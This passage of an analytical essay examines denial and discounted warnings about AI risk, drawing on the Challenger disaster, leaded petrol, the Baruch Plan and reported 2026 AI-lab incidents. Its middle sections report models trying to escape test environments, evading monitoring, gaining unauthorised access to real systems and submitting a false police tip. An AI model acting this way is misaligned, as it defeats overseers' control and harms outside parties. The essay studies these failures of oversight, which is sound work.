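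The model shows that denial can spread among people who each respond sensibly to their own feelings and interests, but not how often this happens. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm or market. The best evidence he cites comes from the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a home at the peak, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They probably would not have put their own savings into the same market if they had known that the securities they sold were bad.

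### Who says that the AI industry is in denial

Accusations about the AI industry often mix denial with deception. Hinton said in a 2025 podcast interview that many people in big companies were playing down the risk in public, though he made an exception for Hassabis. If they play it down only in public, they are deceiving others, and better evidence will not change what they say.

The people who run the leading companies may be wrong to continue, but they aren't simply denying the risk. Anthropic's warning to investors is one sign of this. Another is that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

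Motivated reasoning is more likely to explain the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium", that one's own company is the safest one to build the technology. Chief executives would like to believe this, and those who do cannot all be right. But they may also believe it innocently, because each knows far more about his own company's precautions than about anyone else's.

Among investors, Marc Andreessen is an obvious person to suspect of motivated reasoning. He argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world and dismissed the idea that it might kill everyone, and he has since helped to fund the campaign for light regulation. He has a large stake in AI, but this doesn't show that the stake produced his opinion, because he may have invested when he was already optimistic. For officials, another explanation is often more plausible than denial. Bessent's support for testing, for example, suggests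 that he accepts that there are risks but worries more about China.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered in 2018 whether scepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool, as scepticism about tobacco and climate science had. He thought most of it was still honest debate, but that companies would have a strong profit motive to exploit it. He expected that they would probably succeed because the subject is so uncertain and there were already many sincere sceptics to quote. The AI industry has since spent heavily on politics, as he would have expected, although a campaign for lighter rules does not have to cast doubt on the evidence. His warning could also do harm if people use it to dismiss honest sceptics.

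### What researchers believe

Many AI researchers acknowledge a serious risk, which suggests that building AI for a living does not generally lead to denial. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent put it at 10 percent or more. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

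Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about the arguments. Only 21 percent of all those he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The unconcerned experts may be avoiding unwelcome ideas, or they may be busy or have decided from a summary that the subject was not worth their time. Researchers could find out more by offering to pay them to spend an hour reading the arguments. Someone who is merely busy should accept if the payment is high enough, so someone who refuses a generous offer is probably avoiding the subject.

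The people who answer such surveys may be more worried than those who don't, and both surveys came before the much more capable systems of 2026. The surveys also show what researchers believe but not why. Comparing researchers who own shares in AI companies with those who don't would be more informative, but not decisive, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to work for the companies that grant the shares.

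### The same charge against those who warn

People who warn of catastrophe have interests too. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen described AI safety experts as people paid to be doomers. In October 2025 David Sacks, at the time President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic does attract customers and recruits partly through its reputation for safety. Charities that work on AI risk depend on donors who fear it, and a researcher known for predicting disaster would lose some standing by announcing that the danger was small.

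Kunda's findings apply to these people as much as to the engineer. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to look for faults in every reassuring test. Their wishes conflict, however, because a safety researcher who became convinced that AI was harmless would lose a mission but could expect to live longer. People can also make far more money building AI than warning about it.

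When Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his warnings about AI, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

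### What a motive is worth as evidence

A motive is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an engineer will call a safe model safe 90 percent of the time. She would also call a dangerous model safe 20 percent of the time if she had no shares in the company, and 60 percent of the time if she did. Her saying that the model is safe raises the chance that it is safe from 50 to 82 percent if she has no shares, but only to 60 percent if she does. Her shares make her opinion weaker evidence that the model is safe, but it is still evidence of that, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of danger because she is rich.

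If someone gives an argument that others can check, their motive hardly matters. Test data, for example, are the same whoever presents them. This is a reason not to dismiss either Anthropic's warnings or Andreessen's optimism because of motive alone.

To show denial, a critic would need evidence that people judge bad news more strictly than good news. For example, a company might write down in advance which test result would make it stop, get that result, and then dismiss the test as flawed while still trusting equally flawed tests that came out well. Bénabou lists such changes in standards of evidence among the habits that recur in corporate and public disasters. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was not a clear case of denial, because the company blamed its competitors and did not say that the danger had gone away.

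Refusing a free and relevant test would also be evidence of denial, but companies can have legal reasons for not wanting to know. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on what the company knew about its agents' escapes, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to know less. Golman and colleagues point out that ignorance can be a deliberate strategy. A refusal would therefore be stronger evidence of denial if the law barred the use of the results in court.

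The most direct test would copy the bargaining experiments. A developer could randomly split its engineers into two groups and give both the same safety results. It would tell one group before they read the results that they had to defend the model's release, and tell the other only after they had read the results and estimated the risk. If the first group gave lower estimates, the difference would measure how far the assignment had biased their reading. The engineers' shares in the company would not explain the gap, because random selection would spread them evenly between the groups. The developer could then ask the first group to list the strongest reasons against release, to see whether the gap closed.

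## How organisations discount warnings from inside

A company can miss a danger even if its engineers read the evidence fairly and report it honestly, because the report still has to reach someone with the power to stop the work, and that person has to treat it as a reason to stop. The best-studied failure of this kind is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, which engineers had advised against the night before. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

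### Seal damage that became normal

Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep the gas in. The designers had not expected gas to damage the seals at all. Gas first damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and by January 1986 inspectors had found heat damage to the seals in this type of joint on seven flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers tried one fix after another, including a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

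The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When people repeatedly see a departure from the standard without bad results, they gradually come to treat it as normal. Vaughan had expected to find wrongdoing, but she found that the three most controversial apparent rule violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Her later article *System Effects* adds that many parts had problems on every mission, so a damaged seal did not stand out as a sign of danger.

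NASA was right to take some reassurance from the safe flights, but it took more than they justified. Suppose its engineers had at first thought there was a 50 percent chance that the damage was harmless and a 50 percent chance that it would destroy the shuttle on one flight in five. Even in the dangerous case, seven damaged flights in a row would all return safely 21 percent of the time. Seven safe returns should therefore have lowered the probability of the dangerous case from 50 to 17 percent. That still leaves about a 3.5 percent chance of losing the next damaged flight, and this estimate applies only if conditions are like those of the earlier flights, whereas Challenger launched in much colder weather.

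### The night before the launch

Allan McDonald represented Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, at the launch site. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, he recalls hearing that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) by morning and worrying that the seals would not work properly. Thiokol and NASA arranged an emergency teleconference.

Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials objected that seals had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers recommended the launch over their engineers' objections. McDonald refused to sign the recommendation, so his superior did.

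Contractors normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but on a conference call the night before the Challenger launch, as the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified, the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they did not have enough data. When data are thin, whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. If losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay, waiting a day is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, and nobody on the call could have shown that the cold added less risk than that.

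The engineers also had better evidence than they used. Their charts showed only the flights with damaged seals, and these had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. The commission also found that the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had initially advised against the launch.

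### Objections to Vaughan's account

The commission put more weight on commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* contrasts Vaughan's account with the usual one, in which managers short of time and money knowingly overrode their engineers. The accounts are compatible, because years of pressure to launch can shape what an organisation's rules allow. According to PSNet (2005), a US government site on patient safety, Vaughan identified two causes besides schedule pressure: groups that kept their knowledge to themselves, and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results.

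The damage never came to seem normal to everyone, which is harder for Vaughan's account to explain. Six months before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Normalization may explain why managers were calm, but to explain why their view prevailed over his, we need to know who had the authority and what they stood to lose by waiting.

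Engineers voiced their doubts the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, so self-censorship can't be the main reason their warning failed. Until 1996, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the leading explanation was groupthink, in which members of a confident group censor their own doubts and dismiss outsiders. Parts of that explanation fit, since the engineers worked for an outside firm and NASA had never lost a crew in flight, which could have made it confident.

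Vaughan also began with a disaster and worked backwards. Every complex organisation tolerates some known faults, and most of those faults never kill anyone. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years of tolerated foam damage, is a second case, but it happened at the same agency. Nobody knows how often organisations normalise a fault and come to no harm, so if we found this pattern in an AI company, we would not know how close it was to an accident.

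### Four simpler ways to lose a warning

NASA's accidents also illustrate simpler failures. An organisation may classify a dangerous incident as minor. NASA treated foam strikes mainly as a repair problem until one fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Teams that divide responsibility may each know only part of the danger, as the officials who approved Challenger's launch did. Deadlines make checks look like delays. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA was working towards a fixed date for the next stage of the space station, and managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing.

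The last failure is punishing dissent. Thiokol removed McDonald from his job after he told the commission about the teleconference, and restored him only after members of Congress objected. A penalty that comes too late to suppress one warning may still discourage later ones.

### Deadlines at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a September 29 report by the New York Times, which saw the messages. The employees said that the company took no extra precautions afterwards. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the story, also reports outside researchers' claims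 that OpenAI at first disregarded security flaws they had found.

According to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for concerns, and acted at once when outsiders reported flaws. He added that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its research. Employees said that the company's president and its head of information security made most everyday security decisions, with little involvement from Altman.

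The reported exchange resembles the Challenger teleconference in that the executives answered a question about safety with a point about the schedule. The case would be different if they had also explained why the existing monitoring was good enough. The story doesn't establish that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

David Robinson, who supervised the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases, resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic in October. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little care. Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to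 improve its safety measures.

NASA also fixed faults between flights, and learning from small failures is valuable. But it becomes dangerous when each failure that does little harm makes the next, larger one seem acceptable. Robinson thinks the failures are growing as AI models become more capable, and he wants several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster.

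### Too many incidents to read

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. In each, a model had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as getting around a restriction or trying to avoid monitoring. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most incidents caused no known harm.

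A large number of escape attempts is partly a result of extensive testing. In one experiment, where the task could not be completed any other way, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts.

The companies still have to find the few incidents that matter. Suppose 30 out of 30,000 are serious, and reviewers correctly classify 90 percent of the serious ones and 99 percent of the rest. They would miss three serious incidents and raise about 327 alarms, of which only 27 would be real. When more than nine in ten alarms are false, even reviewers who do their work well may start to expect the next one to be false too, and anomalies can come to seem normal.

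By September, OpenAI was treating its incidents as more than routine. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that the company published six of them under a new reporting framework. OpenAI also told Mills that it would resume training its most capable models only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Some people at OpenAI considered the Hugging Face break-in a one-off, because the test was unusual and controls had improved since.

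### A false tip that took 81 days to report

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The message was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

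Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier security incidents. It said it had notified every government agency involved, was changing its training, and had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

"Minimal" fairly describes the effect on the police, but the effect was small partly because of a spam filter. A better classification would also record what the same action could have done if nothing outside Anthropic had stopped it. NASA judged foam strikes by past damage, which turned out to be a poor guide to the damage they could do.

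The 81 days cover both finding the tip and reporting it. A legal reporting deadline would shorten only the second part, and finding an incident can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only after discovering more transcripts in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

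All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Because Anthropic ran the models and its partner built the tests, each side could have assumed that the other had checked the connection. The delay looks more like a failure to notice than a discounted warning, since there is no sign that anyone inside Anthropic raised an alarm about the false tip and was ignored.

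### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. A week later, OpenAI gave no details but called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

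In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account to the company's oversight committees. Korbak was the technical contact for METR while it investigated the break-in, and says he followed the rules in place at the time. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that board members and executives knew about the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove this access when she no longer needed it, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press.

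Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the investigation's findings. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues point out that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

An engineer with $5 million of shares might guess that raising a concern carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal, which would cost her the shares. By that estimate, speaking up would cost her $250,000 on average. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so each worried employee has a reason to leave it to someone else.

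Some employees leave instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Resigning draws public attention to a concern, but it also reduces the share of worried employees inside the company. If 30 of 100 employees are worried and half of those leave, the worried share of the staff falls from 30 to 18 percent without anyone changing their mind.

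### When rejecting a warning is reasonable

Journalists and inquiries seldom look for the warnings that came to nothing, so a disaster doesn't prove that the people who rejected a warning were careless. But a manager can have a good record of dismissing false alarms and still have very bad judgement. Suppose a company receives 200 warnings a year and five are right. A manager who rejects them all will be right 97.5 percent of the time. If acting on a warning costs $1 million and ignoring a correct one costs $1 billion, that manager saves $200 million and loses $5 billion.

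It is more useful to look at what the manager did before anyone knew the outcome. If she weighed the warning, a written record from the time should show how she answered its substance. She should also have judged reassuring evidence as strictly as the warning, as in the test for denial.

A written reason for overriding a warning is not enough by itself. Thiokol's managers gave several reasons for recommending the launch, including that the temperature data were inconclusive. That was true, but it was equally a reason not to launch. According to the published account, OpenAI's executives did worse, because they cited the need to release models on time, which does not answer a warning about monitoring. Further messages could change that judgement. The case of the three researchers raises a different question, because OpenAI denies that it was responding to a safety concern.

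### Protecting people who report dangers

California's frontier AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who work on safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly, which should help warnings get past managers who would rather not hear them.

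The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It probably would not cover talking to METR or to a rival company's researchers, which is what Korbak and Balesni were doing. It also does not require a company to act on a warning. The law was probably already in force when the two OpenAI employees sent their emails, but by their account they still did not get the extra monitoring.

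The best evidence on whistleblowers comes from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, quit under duress or lost responsibilities. In health care, where an informant can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

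This suggests that money works better than a promise of protection alone, though health care also differs from other industries in other ways. Money may work less well for AI risk, because an engineer who thinks a test is unsafe may have only her judgement, without the false accounts that a court can check or the lost money that the government can recover in a fraud case.

### What outside evaluators add

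An outside evaluator can look for dangers that no employee has reported, and does not depend on the company for promotion. Anthropic's January incident is good evidence that outside review helps. While preparing material for METR, the company discovered transcripts it had missed, so METR's review led to the discovery before METR had read any of them. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

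Evaluators can still fail in the same ways as employees. A company can ignore their findings, as security researchers say OpenAI first did with the flaws they found. Evaluators also depend on insiders to tell them where to look, and those insiders may say less after seeing METR's main technical contact at OpenAI lose his job. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to keep its promise of lasting access for evaluators and to write down how employees may work with them. Clear rules would also help the company show that a later dismissal was about secrets rather than safety.

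## Historical cases: leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

For about 40 years, the makers of leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research into its safety. Outsiders could not correct them because hardly any were studying the subject. The delay in acting on leaded petrol was mostly due to the pursuit of profit, while the failure to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945 was mostly due to rivalry between states. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the best-known case of countries acting together before the worst harm arrived.

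### How lead got into petrol

In December 1921, chemists at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early. A penny's worth was enough for a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year, as Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl*. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

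Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1922 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked General Motors whether it had considered the effect of leaded petrol on public health. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

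In October 1924, dozens of men at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill with hallucinations and violent delusions, and five died within a week. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths among refinery workers. DuPont's engineers had visited Bayway the month before and judged the precautions "grossly inadequate". A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane because they worked too hard. At a press conference, Midgley washed his hands in the lead additive to try to show that brief contact was harmless, and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions.

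The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found leaded petrol posed little danger to the public. General Motors had paid for them, and the contract let Ethyl comment on and approve the drafts. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead, objected that the researchers had kept the animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

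### Who had to prove what

On May 20, 1925, the Surgeon General brought more than 100 people from industry and public health to Washington to discuss leaded petrol. He had planned for the meeting to last several days and cover alternatives to lead, but it ended in less than seven hours.

The public health scientists wanted Ethyl to prove that its product was safe. Frank Howard, Ethyl's president, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died. Nobody could prove that exhaust fumes had poisoned the public, because leaded petrol had been on sale for only 27 months and lead builds up slowly in the body. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from a month earlier in which Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually"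 that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed the harm.

Ethyl suspended sales while six medical experts investigated. Given seven months, they studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and other workers. They found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning, and in January 1926 they concluded there were "no good grounds" for a ban.

A study of that size could not have ruled out a serious danger. Even if all 252 people had breathed the fumes and none had fallen ill, the true rate of illness could still have been 1 percent. At that rate, a country of more than 100 million people would have over a million cases. Seven months was also too short to reveal a disease that takes years to develop. The experts warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but the Public Health Service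 did not continue it.

### Forty years of the industry's own research

Robert Kehoe, who had defended leaded petrol at the conference, went on to dominate research on the subject. He ran a laboratory in Cincinnati with money from General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl, and was also Ethyl's medical director. He found lead in the workers who handled the additive, but also in other men at the same plant. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level.

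The other men made a poor comparison group because they had also been breathing the plant's air. Suppose a worker who handles the additive has 30 units of lead in his blood, a colleague across the yard has 25, and someone in a world without a lead industry would have 0.3. Comparing the two men suggests that the job adds a fifth to a normal level, but both have around a hundred times the natural amount. Kehoe later looked for people with no exposure and tested farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in the farmers, their food and their utensils, and took this as further evidence that lead was natural.

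His danger levels, 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, remained the standard for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980. Researchers have since found damage to children's brains at 5 micrograms per decilitre and below.

Some of the industry's case was manufactured doubt, a deliberate campaign to make evidence seem weaker than the campaigners know it is. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, was secretly a paid consultant for Ethyl when he wrote an unsigned editorial in a medical journal vouching for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. A week before the conference, he wrote privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to stop public use of lead, but that he feared for human progress under such restrictions.

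Midgley misled people about the alternatives to lead. In April 1925 he told chemists that no other known material would stop engine knock. Yet in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30 percent alcohol, and praised the blend because it did not knock. About two dozen countries were using such blends routinely. He could have argued honestly that lead was cheaper, but that would have invited people to ask how much more they would pay for safety.

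Kehoe is harder to judge, because he may have believed his results. Howard later recalled that the companies had found the argument about natural lead so obvious that they considered the matter settled. That sounds more like motivated reasoning than deceit. Either way, the error became official policy in 1936, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the ground that it was "entirely safe".

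### How leaded petrol ended

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, was trying to date the Earth, which required measuring tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount.

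Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding, and members of Caltech's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to get rid of him. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments later confirmed his findings.

Patterson's evidence might have taken much longer to prevail if the car makers' interests had not changed. General Motors, which had invented leaded petrol, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In the 1970s, car makers began to fit catalytic converters to clean up exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so General Motors now needed unleaded petrol. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered lead reductions on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the agency declined to rely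 on a 1972 scientific review because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. Lead producers fought the rules in court and lost.

Leaded petrol had nearly disappeared from the American market by 1986. It took 2 years to get lead into petrol and 60 to get it out, according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). The rest of the world took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, used up its supply in July 2021, 99 years after the Surgeon General's letter, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021).

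United Nations officials estimate that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, but that figure is rough. In 1985 the EPA put American deaths from lead-related heart disease at up to 5,000 a year before the phase-out. The same rate across today's world population would come to about 170,000 deaths a year, a seventh of the UN figure. The gap may be partly because the EPA counted only heart disease and because scientists have since found harm at much lower levels of lead. Neither figure includes the damage to children's intelligence.

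Competition explains little of this delay. In 1923 one of the du Ponts urged speed because every day saved meant a day's advantage over possible competitors, and the haste may have led to workers' deaths. But Ethyl's owners fought a national ban even though it would have applied equally to every refiner. By the test in the first section, this suggests that their motive was profit.

The demand for proof of harm is a problem for AI too, because nobody can prove that a model will cause a catastrophe before it does. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. But AI has many more independent critics than leaded petrol had in 1930, and some heads of AI companies warn about it themselves. The United States also did not need other countries' consent to end its use of leaded petrol, and after it did so, lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters. Although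 the country had waited 50 years to act, everyone born afterwards still got most of the benefit.

### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, nobody could deny that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and no private company owned them, but rivalry was still enough to defeat the first attempt to control them.

In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential member. The committee concluded that inspection alone would not work, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) explains. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Inspectors could then recognise cheating more easily, because any uranium plant outside the authority would be a violation, whether it was for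 electricity or bombs. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

The committee relied on openness to give early warning rather than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it to include swift penalties for violators that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

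Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the weapons before working out the controls. Each government was asking the other to go first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and trust the United States to disarm later, while the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs and trust the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

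Suppose each government would gain 5 from a world without the bomb, compared with an arms race, but would lose 10 if it disarmed first and the other then broke its word. It would disarm first only if it thought the other at least 67 percent likely to follow. Smaller steps can lower that figure. If the first step put only 1 at risk, and an honest reply showed that the other side would carry out the rest, a 17 percent chance would be enough. But the American arsenal was hard to trade away in small steps, because it held only about nine bombs in mid-1946. A country with even a few bombs would have had a huge advantage over a rival with none.

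Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishments gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so the rule would have let America's friends vote to punish the Soviet Union. It would have added little protection, because no vote could force a great power to accept punishment without a war.

Neither side did much to earn the other's trust. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme. Each side could see the other's precautions as a threat, a problem known as the security dilemma. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

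*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which it calls a largely symbolic sacrifice in arms control. The sacrifice would have been real for Stalin, who would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a closed country and stop building the bomb. He might have refused any plan, but we can't tell, because nobody offered him one that left the Soviet Union no worse off than the United States. China is in a similar position on AI today.

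Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are more hopeful, concluding in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Extracts in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* add that it helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and there is a sense of crisis in world politics. AI may come to meet both conditions. But the 1946 plans for controlling nuclear weapons also met them and had official US backing, and the Soviet Union still found them unacceptable.

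### What arms control achieved later

Governments then settled for less. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to inspect civilian nuclear material, banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. In 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech, the first SALT agreements capped American and Soviet missiles. ControlAI notes that SALT did little to reduce the arsenals but led to treaties that did. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade or so, but only nine have it today.

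Limits on large arsenals can survive imperfect inspection. Ten hidden bombs could decide a war if both sides had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but would make no difference if each were allowed to keep 10,000. Satellite photographs of missile silos also helped with verification. Signore Galilei concludes that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, and the nuclear record supports this.

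Partial limits on nuclear weapons left the United States and the Soviet Union able to destroy each other for decades, and the world may have survived partly by luck. Similar measures would suit AI only if minor cheating did little harm. If a secret lead of a few months could grow into a decisive one, an agreement on AI would need inspections almost as strict as those needed to abolish nuclear weapons.

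### How countries agreed to protect the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports a 1971 estimate that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

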